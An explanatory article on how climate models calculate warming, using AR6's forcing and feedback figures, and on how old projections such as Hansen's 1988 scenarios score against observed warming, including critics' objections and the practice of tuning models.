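# How climate projections are tested, graded and explained to the public

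## What a climate model calculates and what the IPCC does

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how the Earth's atmosphere, ocean, land surface and ice behave over decades or centuries, given the strength of sunlight, volcanic eruptions, and the amounts of carbon dioxide and other gases in the air. Scientists use these models to estimate how much the Earth would warm if people emitted greenhouse gases at different rates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose members are governments, periodically has scientists review this work and other published climate research and judge how well the evidence supports each conclusion. Its latest full assessment, the sixth (AR6), came out between 2021 and 2023, and a seventh is in preparation.

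### Physical laws on a grid

The core of a climate model is the physics that weather forecasters use. Air and water obey conservation laws, which say that mass, energy and momentum can move around, and energy can change form, but the totals must balance. The equations for these laws give the rate at which wind, temperature, pressure and humidity are changing at any point, given their current values there and nearby.

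Because nobody can solve the equations exactly for a whole planet, modellers divide the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes, commonly around 100 km across and stacked in dozens of layers. The program stores one value of each quantity for each box. At each time step, it calculates how much air, heat and moisture cross the sides of the box, adds the sunlight absorbed there, subtracts the heat radiated away and updates every value. A step usually covers well under an hour, so simulating a century takes millions of them.

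*Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of AR6's volume on physical science, traces the method used in climate models to Vilhelm Bjerknes, who applied the equations of fluid motion to the atmosphere in the early 1900s, and to Lewis Fry Richardson, who published a scheme for solving them numerically in 1922. Electronic computers made the scheme practical for weather forecasting around 1950. In the 1960s researchers began using similar programs to simulate much longer periods and study climate, and the first model to join an atmosphere to an ocean with realistic topography appeared in 1975. Many current models also include vegetation and the carbon cycle. Some centres now use one program for both weather and climate, so forecasters can check a large part of the climate model against real weather every day.

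A climate run takes a starting state and outside influences as inputs and produces simulated weather, which researchers average into climate. Modellers do not enter a rate of warming, but they do adjust some uncertain constants until the results match chosen observations. This practice, called tuning, weakens any later test against the same observations.

### Clouds and other things too small for the grid

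Many important processes are far smaller than a grid box, and clouds are the most troublesome of them. A fair-weather cumulus may be a kilometre wide, so a box 100 km across can hold thousands or none, but the program has a single humidity for the whole box. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, the plain-language companion to the same volume, Allan, Arias and colleagues give this mismatch of scale as a reason why global models have projected different changes in clouds, particularly over the subtropical ocean.

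Modellers represent processes smaller than a grid box with parameterisations, simplified formulas that estimate the combined effect of a small process from the average conditions in the box. A basic one for cloud cover uses the box's relative humidity to calculate the fraction of the box that cloud fills. This fraction is zero below some threshold, such as 80% humidity, and rises to complete cover at saturation. The formulas in use are more elaborate, and models have others for thunderstorms, turbulence near the ground and the drag of mountains on the wind.

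Modellers have little choice about the conservation laws but a good deal about parameterisations. Two competent groups can pick different formulas that both look reasonable in today's climate but respond differently to warming. For example, in many older models, clouds over the Southern Ocean contained too much ice and too little supercooled water (droplets that stay liquid below freezing point). As the air warms, liquid droplets replace cloud ice and make the clouds brighter, so they reflect more sunlight and offset some of the warming. When some groups made the present-day clouds more realistic, there was less ice to convert to liquid, so the offsetting effect shrank or disappeared and the projected future climate changed.

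### Forcing and feedback

One can understand the overall size of the warming without a grid by treating the Earth as a single object that gains and loses energy. Averaged over the globe, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre. Clouds, airborne particles and bright surfaces reflect about 100 of those watts, and the Earth sends about 239 to space as heat radiation. In *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, the seventh chapter of the volume, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues estimate this small but persistent surplus at 0.79 watts per square metre (W/m²) for 2006 to 2018. About nine tenths of it warms the ocean.

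A radiative forcing is a change in this balance imposed by something such as added carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide that people added between 1750 and 2019 produces a forcing of 2.16 W/m². Aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, which produces a forcing of about –1.1 W/m². The total forcing from all human influences is 2.72 W/m², with a range of 1.96 to 3.48, and uncertainty about aerosols accounts for much of that range. Doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level would produce a forcing of 3.93 W/m².

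A feedback is a response to warming that strengthens or weakens the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and sea ice uncover darker land and water, which absorb more sunlight. Carbon dioxide also alters clouds and the temperature of the upper atmosphere directly, before the surface has warmed. AR6 counts those direct adjustments as part of the forcing and uses the word feedback only for responses that depend on surface temperature, however fast or slow.

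Forster and colleagues connect the two ideas in one equation:

ΔN = ΔF + α ΔT

Here ΔF is the forcing, ΔT the change in global surface temperature, and ΔN the resulting energy imbalance at the top of the atmosphere. The net feedback parameter, α, is the change in that imbalance for each degree of warming. It has to be negative in a stable climate, since a warmer planet must lose more energy if it is ever to return to balance. Once balance returns, ΔN is zero, and the warming is the forcing divided by the size of α:

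ΔT = –ΔF / α

### The calculation with AR6's numbers

The simplest case includes only one response to warming, the extra heat that a warmer object radiates, which climate scientists call the Planck response. A surface at the Earth's average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C) radiates about 5.4 W/m² more for each degree of warming. The greenhouse effect keeps around 40% of the surface's radiation from reaching space, which leaves a little over 3 W/m² per degree. Forster and colleagues arrive at 3.22 from more detailed calculations. With this response alone, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 3.93 / 3.22, or 1.2°C.

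The table adds the feedbacks to that figure one at a time. The feedback values are Forster and colleagues' central estimates, in W/m² per °C, and the last column is 3.93 divided by the running total.

| Response added | Its value | Running total (α) | Warming from doubled CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra heat radiation (Planck response) | –3.22 | –3.22 | 1.2°C |
| Water vapour, and the change of temperature with height | +1.30 | –1.92 | 2.0°C |
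| Less snow and ice | +0.35 | –1.57 | 2.5°C |
| Clouds | +0.42 | –1.15 | 3.4°C |
| Vegetation, chemistry and natural particles | –0.01 | –1.16 | 3.4°C |

The feedbacks multiply the basic response by about 2.8. They do not cause runaway warming, because the total stays below zero.

The warming each feedback adds in the table depends on the order of the rows. Clouds add 0.9°C there, but if the cloud feedback were the only one, the same +0.42 would raise the warming from 1.2°C to just 1.4°C. Each feedback shrinks the denominator, and a further reduction has more effect when the denominator is already small. For the same reason, uncertainty about feedbacks extends the range of possible warming further upwards than downwards. Clouds, the process that models represent least directly, are the largest source of this uncertainty. AR6's very likely range for the cloud feedback runs from –0.10 to +0.94,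 which gives warming of 2.3°C at the low end and 6.1°C at the high end if every other row stays the same.

The 3.4°C estimate is based only on an understanding of the individual processes. The IPCC's best estimate in AR6, 3°C, also draws on the warming since the 19th century and on ancient climates. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first calculation of this kind in 1896 and got 5°C to 6°C.

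### Two measures of sensitivity

The last column gives equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the global warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause once the climate has settled. AR6's definition excludes the slow response of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, which may take thousands of years. It treats the doubled concentration as fixed, so it also excludes any extra carbon dioxide that warming might release from soils or the ocean.

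Even without ice sheets, a simulated ocean needs many centuries to settle, and few groups have the computer time to run a model that long, so groups usually estimate the final warming from a shorter run. They abruptly quadruple the carbon dioxide, run the model for 150 years, plot the energy imbalance against the warming for each year, and extend the line through the points to where the imbalance would be zero. They then convert the result to the warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. This method assumes that α is constant, so that the points lie on a straight line, but α is not quite constant. Forster and colleagues have high confidence that it becomes less negative as the Earth warms, so that each further unit of forcing has a somewhat larger effect, though they could not say by how much.

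The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, which takes 70 years. AR6's best estimate is 1.8°C, well below the ECS because the ocean is still taking up heat. If α stays at –1.16, 1.8°C of warming offsets about 2.1 of the 3.93 W/m², and the ocean is absorbing most of the rest. Neither measure is a forecast for a particular year, since carbon dioxide does not actually rise by a steady 1% a year and is not the only influence on temperature. But models with a high ECS or TCR generally show more warming in realistic simulations too, which is why much of the debate about future warming is about these two numbers.

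### Why climate can be calculable when weather is not

Forecasters cannot predict the weather a month ahead, and a common objection is that they can therefore hardly predict the climate in 2100. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained why weather forecasts have this limit. In 1963 he showed, with a very simple model of rising and sinking air, that two runs from almost identical starting points drift apart until they have nothing in common. The real atmosphere behaves in much the same way. Instruments cannot record every gust, so a forecast starts with small errors, which grow and have usually swamped it after roughly two weeks, though the exact limit is still a matter of research. Beyond that limit, a forecast for a given day is little better than the average for the season.

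Climate is that average, along with the spread around it and the frequency of extremes. Two model runs with different starting points will have different weather on every date, but their global temperatures averaged over several decades will be nearly the same, because sunlight, greenhouse gases and the other terms of the energy budget constrain that average. For the same kind of reason, a person can tell in January that July in Paris will be warmer without being able to predict the weather there on 20 July.

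Even with no change in forcing, the climate fluctuates from year to year and decade to decade as heat moves between the ocean and the air. The best-known example is El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. Scientists call these fluctuations internal variability. The effects of volcanoes and the Sun are also natural, but they count as forcings. Chen and colleagues note that internal variability can mask or exaggerate human-caused change for a decade or so, especially in a single region. The tropics have warmed less than most of the world, but the change is clearer there because tropical temperatures vary so little from year to year.

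To measure internal variability, modellers run one model many times with identical forcing and slightly different starting states. Any differences between the runs are due to internal variability. Forster and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment with 100 runs of a German model over the historical period, in which internal variability alone spread the feedback parameter inferred from the simulated record by 0.5 W/m² per °C. That is large compared with the assessed value of –1.16 W/m² per °C. The real climate has only one history, so even a perfect record of past warming would leave some doubt about the sensitivity.

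### Projections and scenarios

A climate model cannot calculate how much coal people will burn. Climate scientists therefore distinguish a projection from a prediction of what will happen, such as a weather forecast. A projection is an estimate of what would happen if emissions, or the resulting forcing, followed an assumed path, called a scenario.

AR6's volume on physical science relied mainly on five scenarios, all starting in 2015. In a label such as SSP2-4.5, "SSP" stands for Shared Socio-economic Pathway, the first digit identifies a storyline about population, economic growth and policy, and the last number is the approximate forcing in 2100 in W/m². In SSP5-8.5, carbon dioxide emissions roughly double by 2050, and the forcing by 2100 is more than twice what doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause. Emissions take until 2100 to double in SSP3-7.0 and stay near current levels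 until the middle of the century in SSP2-4.5. In SSP1-2.6 and SSP1-1.9, they fall to net zero around or after 2050, and people then remove more carbon dioxide than they emit.

The volume did not assess how likely any of these paths is, so the SSP5-8.5 result is not a statement of what the IPCC expects, and a projection is not wrong merely because emissions took a different path. This dependence on an assumed path also makes projections harder to check, because a fair test has to separate errors in the assumed forcing from errors in the model's response to it. The choice of scenario makes little difference to global temperature over the next couple of decades but a large difference by the second half of the century.

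### What the IPCC does

The IPCC was founded in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990. It recruits scientists to read the published literature, weigh it and write down what it supports. Forster and Storelvmo, for instance, coordinated a team of ten lead authors on their chapter, with several dozen other contributors and three review editors. The IPCC does no research of its own and runs no climate models. Modelling centres around the world run the models, and many of them perform the same experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) so that others can compare the results.

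The IPCC divides its work among three groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III covers ways to limit it. They publish their reports in cycles of several years. The sixth cycle, which began in 2015, produced one report from each group, three special reports on narrower subjects, including 1.5°C of warming, and a Synthesis Report that combines their findings.

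Each working group's report presents its findings at several levels of detail. Working Group I's contribution to AR6 contains twelve chapters and a regional atlas, and every chapter opens with an executive summary. *Technical Summary*, by Arias, Bellouin and colleagues, condenses those summaries for readers with some scientific background. The Summary for Policymakers is much shorter. Governments approve it line by line, and it is the part most journalists and officials read. Section numbers in curly brackets link the condensed statements to the chapters, so a reader who doubts the 3°C can turn to section 7.5.5 and see which evidence the authors used.

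## Checking old warming projections against what happened

The most direct test of a climate model is to compare a projection published decades ago with the temperatures that followed. Modellers more often use a hindcast, a run over past years that they compare with observations, but they may have tuned the model to some of those observations. A projection published in 1975 for the year 2000 avoids this problem because modellers didn't yet know what the temperature would be.

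*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest test of this kind, covering projections of global temperature published from 1970 onwards. One of its four authors, Gavin Schmidt, works at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, which also produced the most disputed model in the test, so the team was not fully independent of the work it tested. The team put its data and code online, and at least one critic has reworked them.

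### The test in steps

The first step is to choose projections by a rule that ignores how they turned out. Hausfather and colleagues accepted any paper up to the early 1990s that gave a path for future temperature and one for future forcing, or at least for carbon dioxide. They found 11 papers with 14 projections and added the main projection from each of the IPCC's first three reports, for a total of 17. They left the 2007 report out of the main results because ten years of observations were too few to support a conclusion.

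The projections from before 1988 came from energy balance models, which are similar to the one-line calculation of forcing and feedback and don't simulate weather. Hansen, Fung and colleagues (1988), in *Global Climate Changes as Forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies Three-Dimensional Model*, used a full but coarse climate model. Each grid box covered 8° of latitude by 10° of longitude, and the ocean currents carried the same amount of heat however much the climate changed.

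The second step is to discard every year before publication. Hausfather and colleagues kept the years from publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if it stopped sooner. They then compared the projected rate of warming with the rate in five observational records. The models give air temperature everywhere, while the records use water temperature over the ocean, which has warmed more slowly. This small mismatch makes the models look about 7% too warm, and the old models' outputs do not allow a correction.

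The last step is to compare warming per unit of forcing, so that a wrong guess about emissions does not count against the physics. Hausfather and colleagues express it as an implied transient climate response (implied TCR):

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT / ΔF is the slope of a line fitted to temperature against human-caused forcing, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. The paper uses 3.7 W/m² for F₂ₓ, a little below AR6's 3.93, but this doesn't affect the comparison because the same constant multiplies both the model's slope and the observed one. If the temperature rises 0.5°C while the forcing rises 1 W/m², the implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.5 / 1, or 1.85°C. The paper leaves out volcanoes and the Sun because a sudden change in forcing does not produce its full warming or cooling at once.

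Some old papers gave only a carbon dioxide concentration. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023), which later applied the same test to the company's projections, calculates the forcing as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the new concentration divided by the old one. For a doubling, that is 5.35 × 0.693, or 3.7.

Hausfather and colleagues then judged each projection in two ways. They called it consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. They also gave it a skill score, following a method that Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, had applied to Hansen's forecast:

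skill = 1 – (error of the projection / error of a "no change" forecast)

The errors are root-mean-square errors, but for straight-line trends the calculation is simpler than that sounds. The error of a no-change forecast is the whole of the observed warming, so the ratio is the projection's percentage error. A projection 30% too high or 30% too low scores 0.7. One that gives twice the real warming scores 0, the same as predicting no warming at all, and anything worse is negative. (Whether "no change" is a demanding enough forecast to beat is a separate dispute among forecasting researchers.)

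### How the 17 projections did

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming over time. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little. Fourteen of the 17 were consistent with the observed warming per unit of forcing. The average skill score was 0.69 on both measures.

| Projection | Years tested | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
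|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 (too high) |
| Benson 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 (too low) | 0.42 (too low) |
| Sawyer 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nordhaus 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67 (too high) | 0.79 |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76 (too high) | 0.82 |
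| Hansen 1981, scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen 1981, scenario 2a | 1981–2017 | 0.77 (too low) | 0.87 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 (too high) | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 (too high) | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 (too low) | 0.28 (too high) |
| IPCC 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe and Stouffer 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
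| IPCC 1995 | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| IPCC 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The brackets mark the projections that were inconsistent with observations, which are not always the ones with the lowest scores. The IPCC's 1990 projection was off by 37% but consistent with observations, while Schneider and Thompson's was off by 24% and inconsistent. The 1990 projection was tested against fewer years of observations, and the range around its score is wider, so a larger error can still fall within the uncertainty. The skill score is therefore a better guide to accuracy than consistency is. The 17 projections are also not all independent, since five came from two papers by Hansen's group.

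The test can identify a bad model. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 calculation gave less than 1°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide and scored 0.19. Gavin Schmidt's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) attributes this to formulas that left out the cooling of the stratosphere and the absorption of sunlight by water vapour. Schneider pointed out the problem in 1975 and redid the calculation with Thompson in 1981, which raised the score to 0.76.

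Supran and colleagues found similar accuracy in 16 projections that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 in internal memos or journals. Between 63% and 83% were accurate by the same statistical standard, and average skill across the set was 0.67 to 0.75. All 16 also came from energy balance models, so they add little evidence about the more elaborate models that followed.

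### Hansen's Scenario B, worked through

James Hansen presented his group's warming projections to the US Senate in June 1988, and people have argued about them since. The projections used three scenarios. Emissions grew fast in Scenario A, and forcing stopped growing after 2000 in Scenario C. Hansen's group described Scenario B, which fell between the two, as "perhaps the most plausible". Scenario B projected about 54% more warming after 1988 than occurred.

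Take the observed warming as 1, so that Scenario B's is 1.54. The skill score for warming over time is then:

1 – (1.54 – 1) / 1 = 0.46

The published score is 0.48, a median over many estimates instead of a single division. Forcing in Scenario B also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened. Dividing one excess by the other gives the error in warming per unit of forcing:

1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21

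The model warmed about 21% too much for the forcing it received, which gives a skill score of 0.79, the same as the published median. Errors in the forcing explain somewhat more than half of the original excess warming.

Schmidt's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018) traces the forcing error to methane, nitrous oxide and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans), which all grew less than the scenario assumed. The scenario's carbon dioxide projection was about right. The overestimate of CFCs alone nearly equals the excess forcing. Hansen's group had designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs.

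The remaining 21% is probably because the model was too sensitive. Its equilibrium climate sensitivity was 4.2°C, compared with AR6's best estimate of 3°C, and Schmidt suggests about 3.6°C would have fitted better. Part of the 21% may come from comparing air temperature with water temperature. If the usual 7% adjustment for this applies to the model, the excess falls to about 13%.

Hausfather and colleagues still call Scenario B consistent with observations on this measure because nobody knows the real forcing precisely. They combined 1,000 estimates of the forcing with the five temperature records, which gave Scenario B a skill score between 0.41 and 0.98. That range includes both a nearly perfect match and a model that is 50% too sensitive.

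Scenarios A and C show a limit of the method. The same program produced all three scenarios, so a perfect correction for forcing would give them all the same error. Instead, Scenario A's forcing grew 97% too fast and its warming was about 62% too high, so its warming per unit of forcing was about 18% too low, while Scenario C's warming per unit of forcing was much too high. This happens because the ocean warms slowly. When forcing climbs quickly, much of the warming is still to come, and when it stops climbing, warming from earlier years continues. Hausfather and colleagues accept that implied TCR works badly for Scenario C and expect it to be reliable only where forcing grows fairly steadily.

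Critics have mostly compared the temperatures alone. According to Schmidt, the climatologist Patrick Michaels told Congress that the forecast was wrong by 300%, using a graph from which he had erased Scenarios B and C. Michaels and Ryan Maue made a better argument in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2018. As summarised by OilPrice, an energy news site, they said that reality had ended up closest to Scenario C. For temperature, that was fair at the time. Between 1984 and 2017 the world warmed by 0.19°C to 0.21°C a decade, compared with 0.28°C in Scenario B and 0.16°C in Scenario C. But Scenario C came close while wrongly assuming that forcing would stop growing in 2000.

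The IPCC's 1990 projection had a similar problem with emissions but a smaller one with the physics. It projected about 37% too much warming, and its forcing grew 55% too fast. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore about 12% too low (1.37 / 1.55 ≈ 0.88), so with the right forcing it would probably have projected slightly too little warming.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Several of the 1970s projections did well because two mistakes cancelled. They left out the delay caused by the ocean, so the surface warmed fully as soon as the forcing changed, which produces too much warming. They also included only one greenhouse gas, carbon dioxide, which produces too little. Mitchell's projection scores 0.91 for warming over time but 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing, because its response to forcing was about 59% too strong. Manabe's was about 49% too strong.

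The critic Nic Lewis had estimated an error of about this size by a different method. In a comment appended to an article by the economist Ross McKitrick (2020), Lewis noted that total forcing had grown more than 50% faster than carbon dioxide forcing since 1970. A model driven by carbon dioxide alone that matched the observed warming must therefore have been more than 50% too responsive. Supran and colleagues defend such models by arguing that other gases and aerosols have roughly offset each other over the past 150 years. But the projections cover only the decades since 1970, so Lewis's figure is the relevant one.

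Wallace Broecker's 1975 paper, which helped to popularise the term "global warming", is the best-known case. It has skill scores of 0.85 and 0.72. Its carbon dioxide estimates were close, at 373 parts per million for 2000 and 403 for 2010, against actual values of 369 and 390, according to *Lessons from Past Climate Predictions*, a blog article on Little Green Footballs. But Broecker had attributed the lack of warming up to 1975 to a natural cooling that was about to reverse. The warming came in 1976 and 1977, as he had predicted, yet in *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*, Broecker (2017) concluded that "my analysis was flawed".

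These cases are good evidence that a matching temperature trend does not by itself show that a model is right. The forcing correction catches some of the lucky projections, including Mitchell's, but it would miss others. Implied TCR depends on both the feedbacks and how fast the ocean takes up heat, so a model whose feedbacks are too strong could still score well if its ocean also absorbs too much heat. Schmidt calls even Sawyer's 1972 projection, which scored 0.83 on both measures, "somewhat fortuitous". Simple models with no simulated clouds or currents did about as well as the complicated ones, which suggests that the test mainly checks the overall size of the response to greenhouse gases and is a weak check on how well a model simulates clouds.

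McKitrick suspects that luck also played a part in the real climate. He argues that the 1970s were unusually cold and that natural fluctuations may have sped up the warming that followed, in which case a model that matched the total warming must be too sensitive. The website Skeptical Science describes a check by Frame and Stone (2012) of how much warming such fluctuations could cause. They took 587 21-year periods from model runs with constant forcing. In 90% of them the temperature changed by less than about 0.19°C in either direction, whereas the world warmed by about 0.39°C from 1990 to 2011. This check relies on models to estimate natural variability. James Annan, who works with Hargreaves, instead compared Hansen's forecast period with the historical record. He reported on the blog julesandjames (2010) that the warming since 1988 was close to the top of the range of past 20-year trends.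 Neither comparison rules out a natural contribution, but both make it hard to attribute most of the warming to natural fluctuations.

### Short records

A trend over 20 or 30 years can depend heavily on what happens near its start or end. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, which no modeller could have forecast. The eruption cooled the world for about two years, which lowered the early part of the record and steepened the trend after 1988. When McKitrick removed the estimated effects of volcanoes and El Niño from one temperature record, its trend for 1988 to 2017 fell from 0.20°C to 0.15°C a decade. Compared with the adjusted record, Scenarios A and B and the IPCC's 1990 projection were all significantly too warm, and the 1995 projection was too cool.

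This adjustment is reasonable, and it makes Scenario B look worse. It is also uncertain, because the difference between the adjusted and unadjusted trends is not statistically significant by McKitrick's own test.

McKitrick also objects to how implied TCR is calculated. Human-caused forcing rises almost every year, and a regression on a series that drifts like this can give a falsely precise answer. One standard remedy is to compare each year's change in temperature with that year's change in forcing. When McKitrick did this, the models again did not differ significantly from observations, but the uncertainty range was so wide that it included zero and negative values. McKitrick concluded that the records are too short to test the models' TCR.

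That seems too strong. The year-to-year change in forcing is tiny compared with the effect of an El Niño, so the remedy removes most of the slow rise that the test is meant to measure. McKitrick concedes that it "wipes out a lot of information". The objection is a good reason to distrust narrow error bars on implied TCR, but it is not evidence that the models were wrong.

### Adjusting for forcing after the fact

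Correcting a forecast once the answer is known is somewhat uncomfortable. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long followed these comparisons, wrote in the comments under Schmidt's 2019 article that "the Hansen forecasts ran hot", whatever the reason. Anyone who planned around Scenario B in 1988 would have prepared for too much warming. McKitrick adds that carbon dioxide has followed the bottom of the IPCC's range since the 1990s, and Hausfather and colleagues agree that most of the old projections put future carbon dioxide too high, some by as much as 40 parts per million.

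But a government deciding how far to cut emissions needs to know how the climate would respond to each option, so only the error in the projected response matters for that decision.

The correction raised the skill score for eight of the 17 projections, lowered it for eight and left one unchanged. It would be more suspect if it had only raised scores. The number of consistent projections rose from 10 to 14, while the average skill score stayed at 0.69. The rise in the count makes the improvement look bigger than the average does because uncertainty about forcing widens many of the intervals, which makes the consistency test easier to pass.

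A more serious weakness is that estimates of the real forcing keep changing. RealClimate (2009), a blog by Schmidt and other climate scientists, put Scenario B's excess forcing at about 10%. By 2018, Schmidt's estimate was 20% to 30%. The two estimates cover different periods, but using a 10% excess would raise the unexplained part of Scenario B's warming from 21% to 40%.

Most of the doubt comes from aerosols. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, argue that aerosol cooling increased from 1970 to 2005 and that climate sensitivity is high. If they are right, total forcing grew more slowly than most estimates imply, and the climate warmed more per unit of forcing. The 1988 model would then look less oversensitive than it does in the 2020 test.

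### The comparison with data to 2025

Eight more years of observations have brought the measured warming trend closer to Scenario B. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives the observed trend since 1984 as 0.23°C a decade in NASA's record, against 0.35°C for Scenario A, 0.29°C for B and 0.15°C for C. Scenario B is now about 26% too warm, compared with about 47% in the same record to 2017, when the observed trend was 0.19°C a decade. The 26% gap would give a skill score of 0.74 before any adjustment for forcing.

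Some of that improvement may be temporary. The years 2023 to 2025 were exceptionally hot, partly because of an El Niño, and that heat at the end of the record steepens the trend, much as the cooling after Pinatubo's eruption does near the start. A year earlier, RealClimate put the figure at 0.22°C.

Newer models have had less time to be tested. Hausfather's *Comparing climate models with observations*, published in The Climate Brink in December 2025, compares three generations of models with observations. Modelling centres ran CMIP3 in about 2004, CMIP5 in about 2011 and CMIP6 in about 2020. Since 1970, the CMIP3 average has matched the observed warming almost exactly, while the CMIP5 average has warmed about 10% too fast and the CMIP6 average about 23% too fast. Some CMIP6 models run too hot, and without them the average is close to that of CMIP5.

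Most of the years since 1970 are hindcasts, meaning that the models simulated them after they had happened. The CMIP3 modelling groups used actual forcings up to 2000 and knew the temperatures almost to 2004. Since those runs were made, observed warming has been faster than in 95% of them. It has also been above the CMIP5 range for the past 18 years or so. Judged only on the years after the forecasts were made, both generations of models have projected too little warming in recent years.

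Hausfather is wary of reading much into this. The world warmed at about 0.4°C a decade from 2011 to 2025, but that period began with a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and had an El Niño near its end. A decade earlier, people made a similar argument in the other direction, when warming between 1998 and 2012 was slower than the CMIP5 models projected. Part of that gap came from a change in how ships and buoys measured the ocean, and much of the rest disappeared as natural fluctuations reversed. The recent gap is larger than the one in 2012.

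Critics still argue that the models are too warm. Roy Spencer (2026), in *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025*, ranks 34 CMIP6 models against an observed trend of about 0.205°C a decade. RealClimate, in *Model-Obs Comparisons*, accuses Spencer of poor practice in comparing models with observations. A comparison that starts in 1979 mostly tests how well these models reproduce the past, because they used observed forcings up to 2014.

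The next several years should help settle whether the older models were too cool. Hausfather and other researchers estimated in 2025 that human influence was warming the world by 0.27°C a decade, which would fit the CMIP6 models that remain after the hottest are removed. If warming continues at 0.4°C a decade, the hottest models will be worth re-examining.

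## Testing models on more than global temperature

A model can match the global temperature record with the wrong sensitivity if its forcing is also wrong. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, give an approximate formula for warming while the forcing is still rising:

ΔT = ΔF / (κ – α)

Here α is the net feedback parameter, which is negative, and κ is the heat that passes into the deep ocean for each degree of surface warming. In the average model κ – α is about 2 W/m² per °C, and the forcing in 2003 was about 1.7 W/m², which gives 0.85°C of warming. The table compares two invented models whose values of α and κ are within the range of real models. Model B is far more sensitive, but its aerosols produce an extra 0.5 W/m² of cooling.

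| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Net feedback, α | –1.3 | –0.7 |
| Equilibrium climate sensitivity | 3.0°C | 5.6°C |
| Ocean heat uptake, κ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Forcing so far | 1.7 W/m² | 1.2 W/m² |
| Warming so far | 0.85°C | 0.86°C |
| Forcing later in the century | 4.0 W/m² | 3.5 W/m² |
| Warming later in the century | 2.0°C | 2.5°C |

Nobody could distinguish between these models using the warming so far, but their projections end up half a degree apart as greenhouse gases come to dominate the forcing.

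Internal variability can also make a better model score worse than its rival by chance. For this reason, *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for testing climate models, scores rainfall, sea ice, clouds and radiation separately instead of ranking models by a single global number. The protocol uses the overall warming since 2015 only to flag models that are inconsistent with it.

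### What modellers tune to

Most observations available for such tests are from years modellers had already seen. In 2014 Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres, and 22 said they adjusted parameters to get the properties they wanted. The most important target was the balance between absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat, which 70% of centres called decisive. An error of 1 W/m² in that balance typically shifts a model's global temperature by 0.5°C to 1.5°C, so an untuned model can drift far from the real climate. Modellers usually correct the error by adjusting clouds, for instance by changing how fast ice crystals fall. Faster-falling crystals leave less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat.

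Centres disagree about whether to tune to past warming. In the survey, 35% rated 20th-century warming as a very important or decisive consideration in developing their models, and 30% said they would not consider it at all. Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers*, report that none of the six tuned directly to the temperature trend or to a preferred climate sensitivity. But three tuned the present-day energy imbalance to be positive, and a model that is gaining heat will tend to warm. The National Center for Atmospheric Research treated a "reasonable" historical trend as its main measure of success, though it did not fine-tune the model to get one. A centre can also discard a version that warms too much, which has some of the same effect as tuning.

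The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg openly tuned its climate model to match past warming. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes how the group corrected some programming errors and found that the model's ECS had doubled to about 7°C, because low tropical clouds thinned rapidly as the sea warmed. The previous version had already warmed more than the real world. The group did not want to put the errors back, so it set out to bring the ECS down to about 3°C.

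A full estimate of ECS takes weeks or months of computing, so the group used a shortcut that could finish overnight. It ran the atmosphere model alone for ten simulated years with observed sea temperatures, ran it again with the sea 4°C warmer everywhere, and compared the energy lost to space. The most effective change was to make small convective clouds mix faster with the air around them, which kept more cloud in place as the sea warmed. The final model had an ECS of about 2.8°C and matched the observed warming very well.

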